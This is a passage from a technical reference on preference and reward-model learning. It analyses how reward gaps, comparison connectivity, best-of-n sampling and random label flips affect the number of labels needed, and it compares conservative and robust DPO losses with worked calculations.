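A large gap is of little use if it can't be inferred from the training pairs. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D would change no probability in the training data, but it could reverse the order of A and C, so more labels on the same two pairs would not determine that order.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this with the formula

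λ = smallest value of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_test(f − g),

where f and g are any two candidate reward functions and Δ is the gap that each assigns to a pair. The numerator is their average squared disagreement about gaps in the training pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and it is large when the two functions disagree about test gaps. If they agree on all the training pairs but not on the test pairs, λ is zero.

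When one prompt has four responses and all pairs are tested equally, λ is 2.67 if annotators compare all six pairs equally often. If they compare only neighbours in a chain (A with B, B with C and C with D), λ falls to 0.78. The error term in the bound is then 3.4 times as large, and reducing it to its previous size takes about 12 times as many labels (calculated for this reference). An error in one link of the chain affects every comparison that crosses that link.

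For a linear reward model, the connectivity λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from differences between embeddings. Pairs with nearly identical embeddings add almost nothing to this matrix, so embedding separation affects the guarantee through connectivity, while the reward gap affects the guarantee directly. Connectivity depends only on which responses annotators compare, so flipping their labels doesn't change it, and a developer can estimate it before paying for any labels. Expanding the model class can lower connectivity but not raise it, because the larger class may include more models that agree on the training pairs but disagree elsewhere.

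### Experiments on gaps and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with known rewards. They generated 16 random items and defined the reward of each item in the context of another as a similarity score between −1 and 1. They trained a small neural network on comparisons.

To widen the gaps, they replaced the original scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which raised the smallest gap to 0.125. Networks trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked pairs more accurately, especially with few labels, and the advantage was largest on the pairs with the smallest original gaps. Even spacing also spreads the scores over almost the whole permitted range, so the typical gap may have grown too.

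A second experiment kept the rewards fixed and varied which responses were used as rejections. "Hard negatives" are rejected responses with high rewards, and "easy negatives" are rejected responses with low rewards. Connectivity was about 4.0 when rejected responses had slightly lower rewards than a uniform sample. It fell to 0.03 with extremely easy negatives and 0.006 with extremely hard ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

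To keep the true rewards fixed under the Bradley–Terry formula, the experiment with easy negatives had to shift the preferred responses as well. At the extreme setting, both responses came from the bottom of the range, so the model was trained on many comparisons between bad responses and few that involved good ones. The result therefore doesn't mean that wide gaps reduce connectivity.

When Pukdee and colleagues chose rejected responses to maximize connectivity, accuracy improved only when the gaps between responses were already wide.

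They then trained four linear reward models on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. The datasets included PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains safety comparisons, and SHP, which derives preferences from Reddit votes. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by a strong reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
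|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP scored higher than the two datasets with a stronger focus on safety despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback, with larger margins and moderate connectivity, scored highest. The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. It comes from only four datasets, which differ in subject matter and probably in label noise. PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF despite a smaller margin and lower connectivity. The table also reports learned margins, whereas the theorem concerns true reward gaps.

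The connectivity figures are also doubtful, because λ should by definition be 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but the figure for UltraFeedback tested on UltraFeedback is 0.0009. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and 10,000 pairs are probably too few to estimate the smallest eigenvalue of such a large matrix well. The order of the datasets may still be informative, but the absolute values probably are not.

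### The margin condition

A few close pairs do little damage if most pairs are clear. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, make this precise with a margin condition. For each prompt, take the best available response and any rival. The condition limits how often the best response wins only narrowly:

P(winning probability − 1/2 ≤ t) ≤ c·t^(α/(1−α)),

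for every t between 0 and 1/2. The outer probability is over prompts, c is a constant, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, the permitted share of near-ties is proportional to t. With α = 0.8 it is proportional to t⁴, so halving t cuts it to a sixteenth. As α approaches 1, near-ties disappear.

If a policy always picks the response with the highest learned reward, the bound on its shortfall in reward shrinks faster as estimation error falls when responses are well separated. Without the separation condition, the shortfall is at most a constant times the squared estimation error raised to the power 1/3. With the condition, the power is 1/(3 − 2α). Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 without the condition, 0.03 with α = 1/2 and 0.007 with α = 0.8 (calculated for this reference). The improvement applies to any method of estimating rewards, because it comes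 from the data, not the network.

The number of labels needed can still be enormous. In the full theorem for neural networks, the squared error shrinks more slowly when the input has more dimensions. With ten dimensions and a smoothness of 2 (roughly, a reward function with two bounded derivatives), halving the shortfall takes about two million times as many labels without the condition and about 16,000 times as many with α = 1/2 (calculated for this reference, ignoring logarithmic factors). Language model embeddings have thousands of dimensions. Since reward models learn from realistic datasets, real rewards must have simpler structure than this theorem assumes. Luo and colleagues also require enough comparisons between the available responses, which is closely related to connectivity.

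Whether real preferences meet the margin condition depends on which responses count as available. If every possible text counts, the condition almost certainly fails, because some responses differ from the best one by a single harmless word. The condition is more plausible for a handful of distinct candidates. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, report that about half of the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one rating point, and about 12% by less than half a point. Doubling the threshold roughly quadruples the share of close pairs, which would correspond to α ≈ 0.67 if rating differences behaved like winning probabilities (calculated for this reference). But the ratings come from language models, and two thresholds give little evidence of how the share behaves near zero, where the condition matters most.

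Luo and colleagues consider their condition verifiable because one can estimate winning probabilities. Doing so would take many labels per pair, and most datasets have only one.

In their experiment on unclear preferences, they trained on 16,384 pairwise comparisons and replaced the winning probabilities of 10–80% of the training pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. As the share of altered pairs rose, the shortfall grew and varied more between runs. The true rewards stayed the same, so many of the altered pairs still had a wide reward gap but received almost random labels. The experiment therefore shows the harm done by uninformative labels, not the effect of responses that are close in true reward.

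### Best-of-n data collection

Developers can widen the gaps by choosing which responses to pair. In best-of-n collection, a model writes n responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best one. The rejected response is either chosen at random from the others or the worst of them. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs.

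Their cleanest result concerns a variant in which the rejected response is a fresh random draw. If F(a) is the share of the model's responses that are no better than a, the learned gap between a and b approaches roughly

(n − 1) · log[F(a)/F(b)]

as the number of pairs grows. This form treats quality as continuous. The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and a median one is 0.6 for n = 2 and 4.1 for n = 8. Between the 99th and 90th percentiles it is only 0.1 and 0.7 (calculated for this reference). The ranking stays correct, but the size of the learned gap now reflects percentiles and n instead of how much better one response really is. Larger n makes the order easier to learn without making any response better than it was.

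Pairing the best response with the worst also widens the gaps near the top. In the matching variant, where the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of n responses, the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles is about 17 for n = 8 (calculated for this reference).

Gaps grow in proportion to n, but connectivity can shrink exponentially. As n grows, the same few excellent responses keep appearing as the preferred ones, and comparisons between mediocre responses become rare. When each best response is compared with a worst one, almost all comparisons in the data are eventually between the two extremes.

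In artificial data, larger n therefore helped when there were few pairs and hurt when there were many. With 131,072 pairs, n = 2 beat n = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, larger n again helped with few pairs, but with more pairs smaller n only matched it.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend large n when labels are scarce, but that advice depends on how one counts labels. They write that finding the best of n responses takes at most log₂ n pairwise comparisons, but a knockout tournament takes n − 1 comparisons over log₂ n rounds. In their UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 matched 8,192 pairs with n = 2. Using n = 16 required twice as many generated responses, and if people judge two responses at a time, it also requires 30,720 comparisons instead of 8,192 (calculated for this reference). Large n saves effort only if a judge can pick the best of many responses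 almost as easily as the better of two, which may be true of images but less so of long texts.

Choosing the most extreme responses isn't always best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt, scored them and trained models with DPO on different pairings. Pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean score usually worked better than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the mean worked much worse.

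### Clear-cut pairs or close ones

Some experiments support keeping only clear-cut pairs. Pang and colleagues trained models with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and results worsened as the rating differences shrank. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured each pair's difficulty by its loss under models trained on other parts of the data. Removing the hardest pairs raised win rates by 9–16% over ordinary DPO on a standard benchmark.

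DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) links this to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations, an explanation that involves embeddings more than reward gaps.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation. Gao, Li and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, saw no improvement and concluded that label noise was not the main cause. This rules out the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, but a large minority could have been. If 30% were wrong, flipping every label in that group would have left 70% wrong. Gao, Li and colleagues suggest instead that hard pairs are too difficult for a small model to learn. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, so there may be less reason to discard hard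 pairs when training larger models.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins under an already trained model. Training on these pairs beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. They argue that DPO gives little weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so the model learns more from close pairs.

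Gao, Li and colleagues discard pairs much like the ones that Qi and colleagues keep, because loss rises as the learned margin falls. Different definitions therefore do not explain the conflict. The models used for scoring, the datasets and the amount of label noise may matter more. Qi and colleagues rank pairs with strongly negative margins first, and in a noisy dataset many of these pairs would have flipped labels.

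Huang and colleagues combine the two quantities by subtracting the size of the learned margin from the estimated reward gap. This favours pairs that a reward model separates clearly but the language model does not yet. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure worked better than selecting by either quantity alone. The mislabelled pair described earlier scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of 1.3, so the method would probably leave it out.

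Close pairs may also be useful for imitation training. Pang and colleagues got better results when they trained the model to imitate the preferred response in each close pair than when they discarded the pair. Imitation ignores the rejected response, so this doesn't show that the model learned to rank close pairs.

Clear-cut comparisons can be a very inefficient way to teach a model to rank close pairs. In the earlier example with true rewards A = 3, B = 2.8 and C = 0, about 270 direct comparisons were enough to rank A against B. Comparing each of them only with C takes about 5,500 labels for the same confidence, because A and B each win nearly every comparison and the small difference between their winning rates is hard to detect. Replacing C with a closer response, with a reward of 1.8, reduces the number to about 1,450 (calculated for this report with a normal approximation).

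The calculation treats the three responses as unrelated, but a reward model can generalize from one pair to another. If it learns from clear-cut pairs that ten factual errors are worse than none, it may also rank a response with one error below a response with none. It cannot generalize this way when the close pair differs in a feature that hardly varied in training. A model trained on thousands of comparisons between correct proofs and nonsense could therefore still be unable to detect one wrong digit in a proof.

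## Why random flips raise the number of labels needed

Random flips multiply the number of labels needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is modest at most of the noise rates estimated for real datasets, but it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.5, where a label is no better than a coin toss.

### One pair with many labels

Suppose k annotators label the same pair, and each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Score a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The expected score is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 at ε = 0.2. A majority vote can go wrong only if the average score is zero or lower, which means that it falls short of its expected value by at least 1 − 2ε. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expected value, then gives

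P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−k(1 − 2ε)²/2).

The error probability is therefore at most δ once k reaches 2 log(1/δ)/(1 − 2ε)². The bound has a square because the random variation in an average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. If flips halve the expected score, the variation must also halve, which takes four times as many labels.

| Flip rate ε | 1 − 2ε | Factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² | Clean labels that 10,000 labels are worth |
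|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 400 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |

One reading of the agreement figures suggests that 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If that is correct and the errors were random flips, the dataset would be only as informative as a cleanly labeled one a quarter of its size.

The bound overstates the number of votes needed. For an error probability of 1%, it gives 26 votes at ε = 0.2 and 230 at ε = 0.4, whereas 13 and about 130 are enough. But its ratio between the two noise levels is nearly right, at 9 instead of 10 (calculated for this reference). With no flips, one vote is enough for a single pair, so the factor can't be read as a multiple of the number of votes that pair would need without flips. It can be read that way when the learner also faces other randomness, such as which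 pairs happen to be in the training set.

### Choosing among ranking rules

A model has to rank pairs that nobody has labelled, so it needs a general rule. Suppose a candidate rule has a true preference risk of R. It disagrees with a recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is flipped. The disagreement rate is

(1 − ε)R + ε(1 − R) = ε + (1 − 2ε)R.

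Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this identity to work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988. The identity means random flips do not change which rule is best, but they shrink the gap between rules, and a smaller gap takes more data to detect. For example, rules with true risks of 5% and 10% disagree with the noisy labels 23% and 26% of the time at ε = 0.2, and 41% and 42% of the time at ε = 0.4. The gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to three and then to one.

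Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every candidate turns this into a sample complexity. If there are H candidate rules and one of them is always right, then choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements gives a preference risk below R, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

N ≥ 2 log(2H/δ) / (R²(1 − 2ε)²).

For a thousand candidates, a target risk of 5% and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 8,500 labels at ε = 0, 24,000 at ε = 0.2 and 212,000 at ε = 0.4 (calculated for this reference). Laird later found a better bound that grows with 1/R instead of 1/R², but it keeps the factor for flips. As data accumulate, the rate at which the best rule disagrees with the labels approaches ε, so the flip rate can be estimated from the data. This works only if one candidate is always right, because otherwise the rule's own errors get counted as flips.

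However, counting disagreements is a poor training method. Diochnos shows that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally hard even for simple classes of rules. Developers instead minimize smooth losses, which don't always keep the order of the candidate rules.

### How separation changes the damage

A simplified model constructed for this reference shows how flips interact with the separation between better and worse responses. In it, each pair is represented by the embedding of the better response minus that of the worse one. These differences follow a normal distribution with mean m and spread τ in each of d dimensions. The ratio S = |m|/τ measures separation in the embeddings.

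The learner takes each recorded difference, preferred minus rejected, and averages all N of them. It then ranks a new pair by checking which response lies further along the average direction. A flip reverses the sign of a difference, so the expected average is

(1 − ε)m − εm = (1 − 2ε)m.

Random flips therefore shorten the average without changing its direction. Only the direction affects the ranking, so flips would do no harm if the data were unlimited.

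With N pairs, the average also contains a random error of about τ/√N in each dimension, or τ√(d/N) in total. When d is large, nearly all of this error is perpendicular to m and tilts the learned direction away from the right one. Flips do not enlarge the perpendicular error, but they shorten the part that points the right way, so the tilt grows. The share of new, correctly labelled pairs that the learner ranks correctly is about

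accuracy ≈ Φ(S / √(1 + d/(N S²(1 − 2ε)²))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table uses d = 100 and N = 1,000.

| Separation in embeddings | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | Limit with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 2 | 97.6% | 97.3% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| S = 0.5 | 66.4% | 63.5% | 56.0% | 69.1% |

The separation S sets the maximum accuracy, Φ(S), and the number of labels determines how close the learner gets to it. At S = 0.5, many pairs have embeddings that point the wrong way, and more data can't fix that. Flips enter the formula only through N(1 − 2ε)², where N is the number of labels and ε is the flip rate. A thousand labels with 40% flips therefore give the same accuracy as 40 clean ones, which is still 94.2% at S = 2.

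At S = 2, getting within one percentage point of the ceiling takes about 140 clean labels, 390 labels at ε = 0.2, or 3,500 at ε = 0.4. At S = 0.5, it takes about 3,200, 9,000 and 81,000 (calculated for this reference). A given flip rate multiplies the number of clean labels needed by the same factor in both cases, so it adds many more labels when the separation is poor.

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, proved similar results for the same averaging learner. In their setting every example lies on the correct side of the true dividing line, so the ceiling is 100%. The learner's error falls below δ once N reaches a constant times

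log(1/δ) · d / (S⁴(1 − 2ε)²),

unless δ is extremely small. Halving the separation therefore takes 16 times as many labels. The simplified model agrees, because far below the ceiling its accuracy depends on S²(1 − 2ε)√(N/d).

Averaging is crude, but it resembles the start of ordinary training. When every learned margin is zero, the logistic loss gives all pairs equal weight, so the first update follows the average difference. Training stopped early can therefore withstand flips much as averaging does.

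### What logistic training learns from flipped labels

Suppose instead that training continues until the logistic loss is as low as possible, on unlimited data. If the model can assign any log-odds to any pair, it matches the recorded preference probability, which is ε + (1 − 2ε)p when the true probability is p. Log-odds are the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, and under the Bradley–Terry model the true log-odds equal the reward gap. With flips, the fitted log-odds are

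log[(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) / (1 − ε − (1 − 2ε)p)].

This expression rises with p and has the same sign as the true gap, so the model still ranks the two responses in every pair correctly. But it cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), because even a perfect response loses to gibberish in a fraction ε of the labels.

| True reward gap | Fitted at ε = 0.2 | Fitted at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
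| 3 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Small gaps are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, while large ones approach the cap (calculated for this reference). At ε = 0.2, gaps of 3 and 6 become almost indistinguishable. As with the compressed rewards in the earlier example, the ranking stays the same, but a policy optimized against these rewards can be much worse.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version. If the learner may choose any function at all, every loss that finds the best classifier from clean labels also finds it from randomly flipped ones. They note the price, which is that rich classes of functions need more data. With limited data, a flexible network trained for long enough can also fit the individual flipped labels instead of the underlying probabilities.

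A reward model gives each response a single score, so its log-odds must add up along a chain of comparisons, as true reward gaps do. Capped log-odds don't add up this way, so a reward model can't fit them exactly, however large its network is.

This can reverse a ranking. Take the earlier responses with true rewards A = 3, B = 2.8 and C = 0, and add D = 1.4. Suppose annotators compare A with C, B with D and D with C, and random flips affect 20% of the labels. Training places A above C by 1.22. It places B above D and D above C by 0.76 each, which puts B above C by 1.52. The model therefore ranks B above A, although A is better, because the cap shrinks A's one large gap proportionally more than B's two smaller gaps. More labels on the same three pairs would only make this wrong ranking more certain (calculated for this reference).

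With clean labels, the same three comparisons would give the right order. If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, flips don't do this damage, because the fitted scores then rank the responses by total wins. Connectivity therefore affects both robustness to flips and the number of labels needed.

### Long and Servedio's counterexample

Random flips can cause worse failures when the model is restricted to a linear function of a few features. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) gives a dataset of four examples that a linear rule can classify perfectly. If labels are flipped at random at any rate above zero, minimizing the loss gives a rule that misclassifies half of the examples. The proof covers smooth convex losses that fall towards zero as the margin grows, including the logistic loss used by DPO.

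The example carries over to preference learning. Each response has two features, and the four pairs have these differences between the better response and the worse one, where t is a small positive number:

- (1, 0), a pair that differs greatly in the first feature
- (t, 5t), which Long and Servedio call the "puller"
- (t, −t), twice, which they call the "penalizers".

The weights (1, 0), which use only the first feature, rank all four pairs correctly. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that the counterexample requires a model without a constant term, because adding one gives a trivial solution. Adding a constant term to a reward model doesn't avoid the counterexample, since the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another.

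A large weight on the first feature gives flipped copies of the first pair a huge loss, so training keeps that weight small. The other three pairs then have tiny margins, and training uses the second feature to increase them. The puller's difference of 5t on that feature outweighs the two penalizers' differences of −t each, so the weight on the second feature grows until the model ranks both penalizers incorrectly.

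At ε = 0.2 and t = 0.01, the logistic loss is lowest with weights of about 1.44 and 13.7. These weights give the large pair a learned margin of 1.44, the puller 0.70, and the penalizers −0.12. Without flips, training could keep increasing the weights until every margin was positive.

This failure occurs only with extreme data. It requires t below about 0.07 at ε = 0.2, and below about 0.0085 at ε = 0.01 (calculated for this reference). In some pairs, the two embeddings must be nearly identical compared with those in other pairs, and the puller must mislead the model about a second feature. Long and Servedio proved that such a dataset exists for each flip rate, but their theorem doesn't cover how often real data resemble it.

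Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear model class is responsible for the failure on Long and Servedio's data. Their training algorithm works with several classes of model. On that data it can fail as badly as before when it builds linear rules, but it finds the best possible predictor when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour rules, at any flip rate below one half. They assume access to every possible example, so their analysis doesn't show how many labels the richer classes need. By this argument, a linear reward model on frozen embeddings is more vulnerable to random flips than a network whose embeddings also change in training.

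### The unhinged loss and its limits

Van Rooyen and colleagues kept the linear model and changed the loss. Their "unhinged" loss is the hinge loss without its floor at zero, or 1 − z for a margin of z. With random flips, its expected value is

(1 − ε)(1 − z) + ε(1 + z) = 1 − (1 − 2ε)z.

Random flips only reduce the slope of the expected unhinged loss, so the best weights of a given length are the same with or without them. Those weights point along the average of the labelled differences, so minimizing the unhinged loss is equivalent to using the averaging learner. Up to scaling and shifting, the unhinged loss is the only convex loss with this strong form of robustness.

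On Long and Servedio's four pairs, the average points in the direction (1 + 3t, 3t), which ranks all four correctly. Van Rooyen and colleagues also tested the losses on random samples of 800 examples from this dataset, with t = 0.5. At ε = 0.4, the hinge loss misclassified 42% of test examples on average, and the unhinged loss misclassified none. At ε = 0.49, even the unhinged loss misclassified 34%, because 800 labels at that flip rate carry less information than one clean label.

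Strong regularization has much the same effect. A large penalty on the squared length of the weight vector keeps all margins near zero, where most standard losses are almost straight lines, so the result approaches the average. But Long and Servedio showed that neither limiting the sum of the absolute weights nor stopping a boosting algorithm early prevents the failure. Their early-stopping result does not apply to gradient descent, because boosting adjusts one weight at a time and gradient descent adjusts them all together.

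Long and Servedio (2021) replied to van Rooyen and colleagues in *The perils of being unhinged*, showing that a method unaffected by flips can still learn a bad rule. In their new example, a quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter near (0, 1) and half at (t, −2t). A linear rule can rank all of it correctly, but for small t the average misranks the last half even when every label is clean. Examples with large differences dominate the average because increasing an already correct margin lowers the unhinged loss as much as increasing a wrong one by the same amount. The simplified model above excludes such cases by assuming the same spread in every direction. Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

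IPO's squared loss involves a similar compromise. For a linear reward model, random flips multiply every learned margin by 1 − 2ε, so the ranking stays the same. But on the original four pairs with t = 0.01, the squared loss misranks both penalizers even without flips (calculated for this reference).

### Why no method can avoid the factor

A better loss can remove the distortions that flips cause, but it cannot restore the information they destroy. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on 1% of pairs, and one of them is right. Only labels on those pairs help to decide between them. A proof in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) measures the information in each such label as

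(1 − 2ε) · log((1 − ε)/ε).

This information is 0.83 at ε = 0.2, 0.081 at ε = 0.4 and 0.020 at ε = 0.45. Near ε = 0.5 it is very close to 2(1 − 2ε)². If the number of labels N, times the share of pairs on which the rules disagree, times this information, is at most 1/2, then every method picks the wrong rule at least a quarter of the time in the worse of the two cases. When the rules disagree on 1% of pairs, the condition holds for N up to about 60 at ε = 0.2, 620 at ε = 0.4 and 2,500 at ε = 0.45 (calculated for this reference).

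Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for asking sensitive survey questions, also shows why random flips unavoidably lose information. Respondents reverse their true answer with a known probability, so nobody can be sure what any individual meant, but a researcher can still estimate the proportions in a large group. Random flips do the same to preference labels. They protect privacy by making each answer less informative, so no method can learn as much from a label that may have been flipped as from a clean one.

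The standard measure of this protection, called local label differential privacy, limits how strongly a recorded answer can point to one true answer over the other. For randomised response the limit is log((1 − ε)/ε), the same quantity that caps the fitted log-odds. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, proved a lower bound for any method of estimating linear rewards from labels with this level of protection. Expressed in terms of the flip rate, the expected squared error is at least a constant times

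(d/N) · (1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²)

for large N. The term in brackets is 5 at ε = 0.4 and 21 at ε = 0.45, and at every flip rate it is between a fifth of 1/(1 − 2ε)² and the full factor (calculated for this reference). The bound is therefore compatible with somewhat lower costs than the table of factors suggests, but not with slower growth as ε approaches 0.5.

Das and colleagues reached the same conclusion about ranking accuracy. In their setting, any learner needs at least on the order of d/(1 − 2ε)² labels, so no method can improve on how averaging scales with dimension and flip rate. Upper bounds for practical methods also contain the factor, including Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee for robust DPO, a version of DPO with the flip rate built into its loss.

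### Relabelling or collecting new pairs

A developer with money for more labels can buy several votes on each pair or one label on each of many new pairs. At ε = 0.2, a majority of three votes is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

Each pair then has an effective flip rate of 10.4%, which gives a factor of 1.6. With three labels per pair, it takes 3 × 1.6 ≈ 4.8 labels to match one clean label. It takes only 2.8 with single labels on new pairs, and 6.4 with five votes per pair. Extra votes make one label more reliable, but a new pair also adds information about responses not yet compared in the training data.

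This calculation ignores the work each new pair requires. Someone has to find a prompt and produce two responses, and an annotator may take much longer to read long responses than to judge them. The last column of the table shows how much work a new pair must require, measured in labels, before three votes become the better choice (calculated for this reference).

| Flip rate ε | Labels per clean label, new pairs | Labels per clean label, three votes | Cost of a pair at which three votes win |
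|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 labels |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 labels |
| 0.4 | 25 | 34 | 0.7 labels |

At high flip rates, extra votes on each pair are worthwhile even when new pairs are fairly cheap. Relabelling is also better when no new pairs are available, as with a fixed set of medical questions, or when the labels will serve as a test set and each must be correct.

Trying to remove every error takes many labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares using single labels with cleaning a whole dataset by majority vote, and finds that the number of labels needed contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² in both cases. Cleaning needs more labels because the number of votes per pair must also grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For 10,000 pairs at ε = 0.2, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 68 votes per pair are enough to make every majority correct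 with 95% probability (calculated for this reference). That is 680,000 labels, while about 28,000 single labels on new pairs would be as useful as 10,000 clean ones.

A trained model can also do the relabelling. Once it is more accurate than the labels it learned from, its predictions can replace them at no further labelling cost. Das and colleagues tried this with images in ten classes, after a privacy procedure had left 33% of the training labels correct. The first model predicted the right class for 59% of all training images, and for 76% of the images where its prediction matched the given label. Retraining on only the matching images raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 63.8%.

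The benefit of retraining also depends on how well the features separate the classes. In an artificial example, it raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the classes were far apart but brought no improvement when they were close together. A model corrects flipped labels most reliably on examples far from the dividing line, and poorly separated data have few of those. Retraining also doesn't remove the 1/(1 − 2ε)² factor that flips introduce. Das and colleagues could guarantee an improvement only when the original dataset was already somewhat larger than d/(1 − 2ε)², because below that size the first model is too inaccurate to correct the labels.

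## Guarantees when the flip rate is built into the loss

A developer who knows the flip rate can put it into the training loss, as two early versions of DPO do. Conservative DPO narrows the learned margins so that no single label counts for too much, while robust DPO widens them to undo the shrinkage that flipped labels cause.

### Two corrections to the same loss

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It applies label smoothing, an older technique that treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of as certain. If z is the learned margin of a pair and L(z) = −log σ(z) is the plain DPO loss, then

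conservative loss = (1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z).

Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

robust loss = [(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Reversing a label changes the plain loss by exactly the margin, L(−z) = L(z) + z, so both formulas simplify:

conservative loss = L(z) + εz

robust loss = L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

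Each correction is linear in the margin. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the same property in gradient form. For a log-linear policy, flipping a pair's label shifts that pair's gradient by a vector that stays constant throughout training.

The conservative loss is lowest at z = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Beyond that point, training pulls the margin back, so a single label can't drive it to infinity. But the loss doesn't correct for flips. If the labels already contain flips at rate ε, smoothing them has the same effect on the fitted margins as flipping them a second time, for a combined rate of 2ε(1 − ε). That is 32% at ε = 0.2 and 48% at ε = 0.4, where even a perfect response compared with gibberish gets a margin of only 0.08 (calculated for this report, assuming unlimited data).

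The robust DPO loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random label flips equals the plain DPO loss on the correct label. If the model ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 3 and the flip rate ε is 0.2, the robust loss is −0.951 when the label is correct and 4.049 when it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.951) + 0.2 × 4.049 = 0.049, which is the plain loss on the correct label.

The correction makes individual losses more variable. In this example, their standard deviation over the flips is 2.0, and it would be 7.3 at ε = 0.4. The standard deviation also grows in proportion to the margin (calculated for this reference).

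*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls the conservative DPO formula "Robust DPO", so published results for robust DPO are comparable only if they use the same formula.

### A loss with no lower limit

As a margin grows, the plain loss approaches zero, but the robust loss keeps falling at a nearly constant rate. Suppose a model fits every label in its training set, including the flipped ones. Raising all its margins from 10 to 20 lowers the average plain loss by less than 0.0001, but at ε = 0.2 it lowers the robust loss by 3.3. The robust loss therefore has no lower bound on such a dataset, and training can always reduce it by increasing the margins on the memorized labels.

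Contradictory labels can prevent this. When several annotators judge the same pair, the robust loss has a lower limit if the share of dissenting labels is at least ε. With ten labels per pair, ε = 0.2 and no uncertainty in the true preference, that share falls below ε about 38% of the time (calculated for this report). Most datasets have only one label per pair, so no labels conflict and only the limits of the model can stop the margins from growing.

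Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming bounded parameters. Their theorem applies to the parameters with the lowest loss within those bounds. In real training, a small learning rate or a limited number of steps may have a similar effect, but the theorem doesn't cover training procedures.

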